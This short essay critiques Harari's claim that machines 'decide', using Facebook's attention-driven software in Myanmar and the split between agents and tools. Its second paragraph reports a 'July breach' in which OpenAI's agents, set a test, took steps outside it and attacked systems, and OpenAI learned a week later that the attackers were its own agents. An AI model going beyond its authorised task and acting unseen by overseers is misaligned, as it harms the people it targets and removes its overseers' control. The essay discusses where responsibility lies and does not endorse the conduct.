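Harari is right that a machine that selects its own actions can surprise its owner in ways a printing press cannot, but he is vague about what counts as a decision. If "decide" only means choosing between actions according to conditions, a thermostat decides when to turn on the heating. If it means having purposes of one's own, the Facebook software probably did not decide anything, since the company had set it to hold people's attention. Calling the software an agent can also make it easier to overlook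 the managers who chose that goal and kept it after people in Myanmar had warned them.

The division into agents and tools also hides differences of degree, because the same model can suggest one line of code or work alone for a day. Asking who supplied each part of the direction is more informative. In the July breach, people at OpenAI chose the goal and started the test, and the agents chose the steps, including some outside the test. People could still stop them, but OpenAI did not know that the attackers were its own agents until a week after the attack ended.
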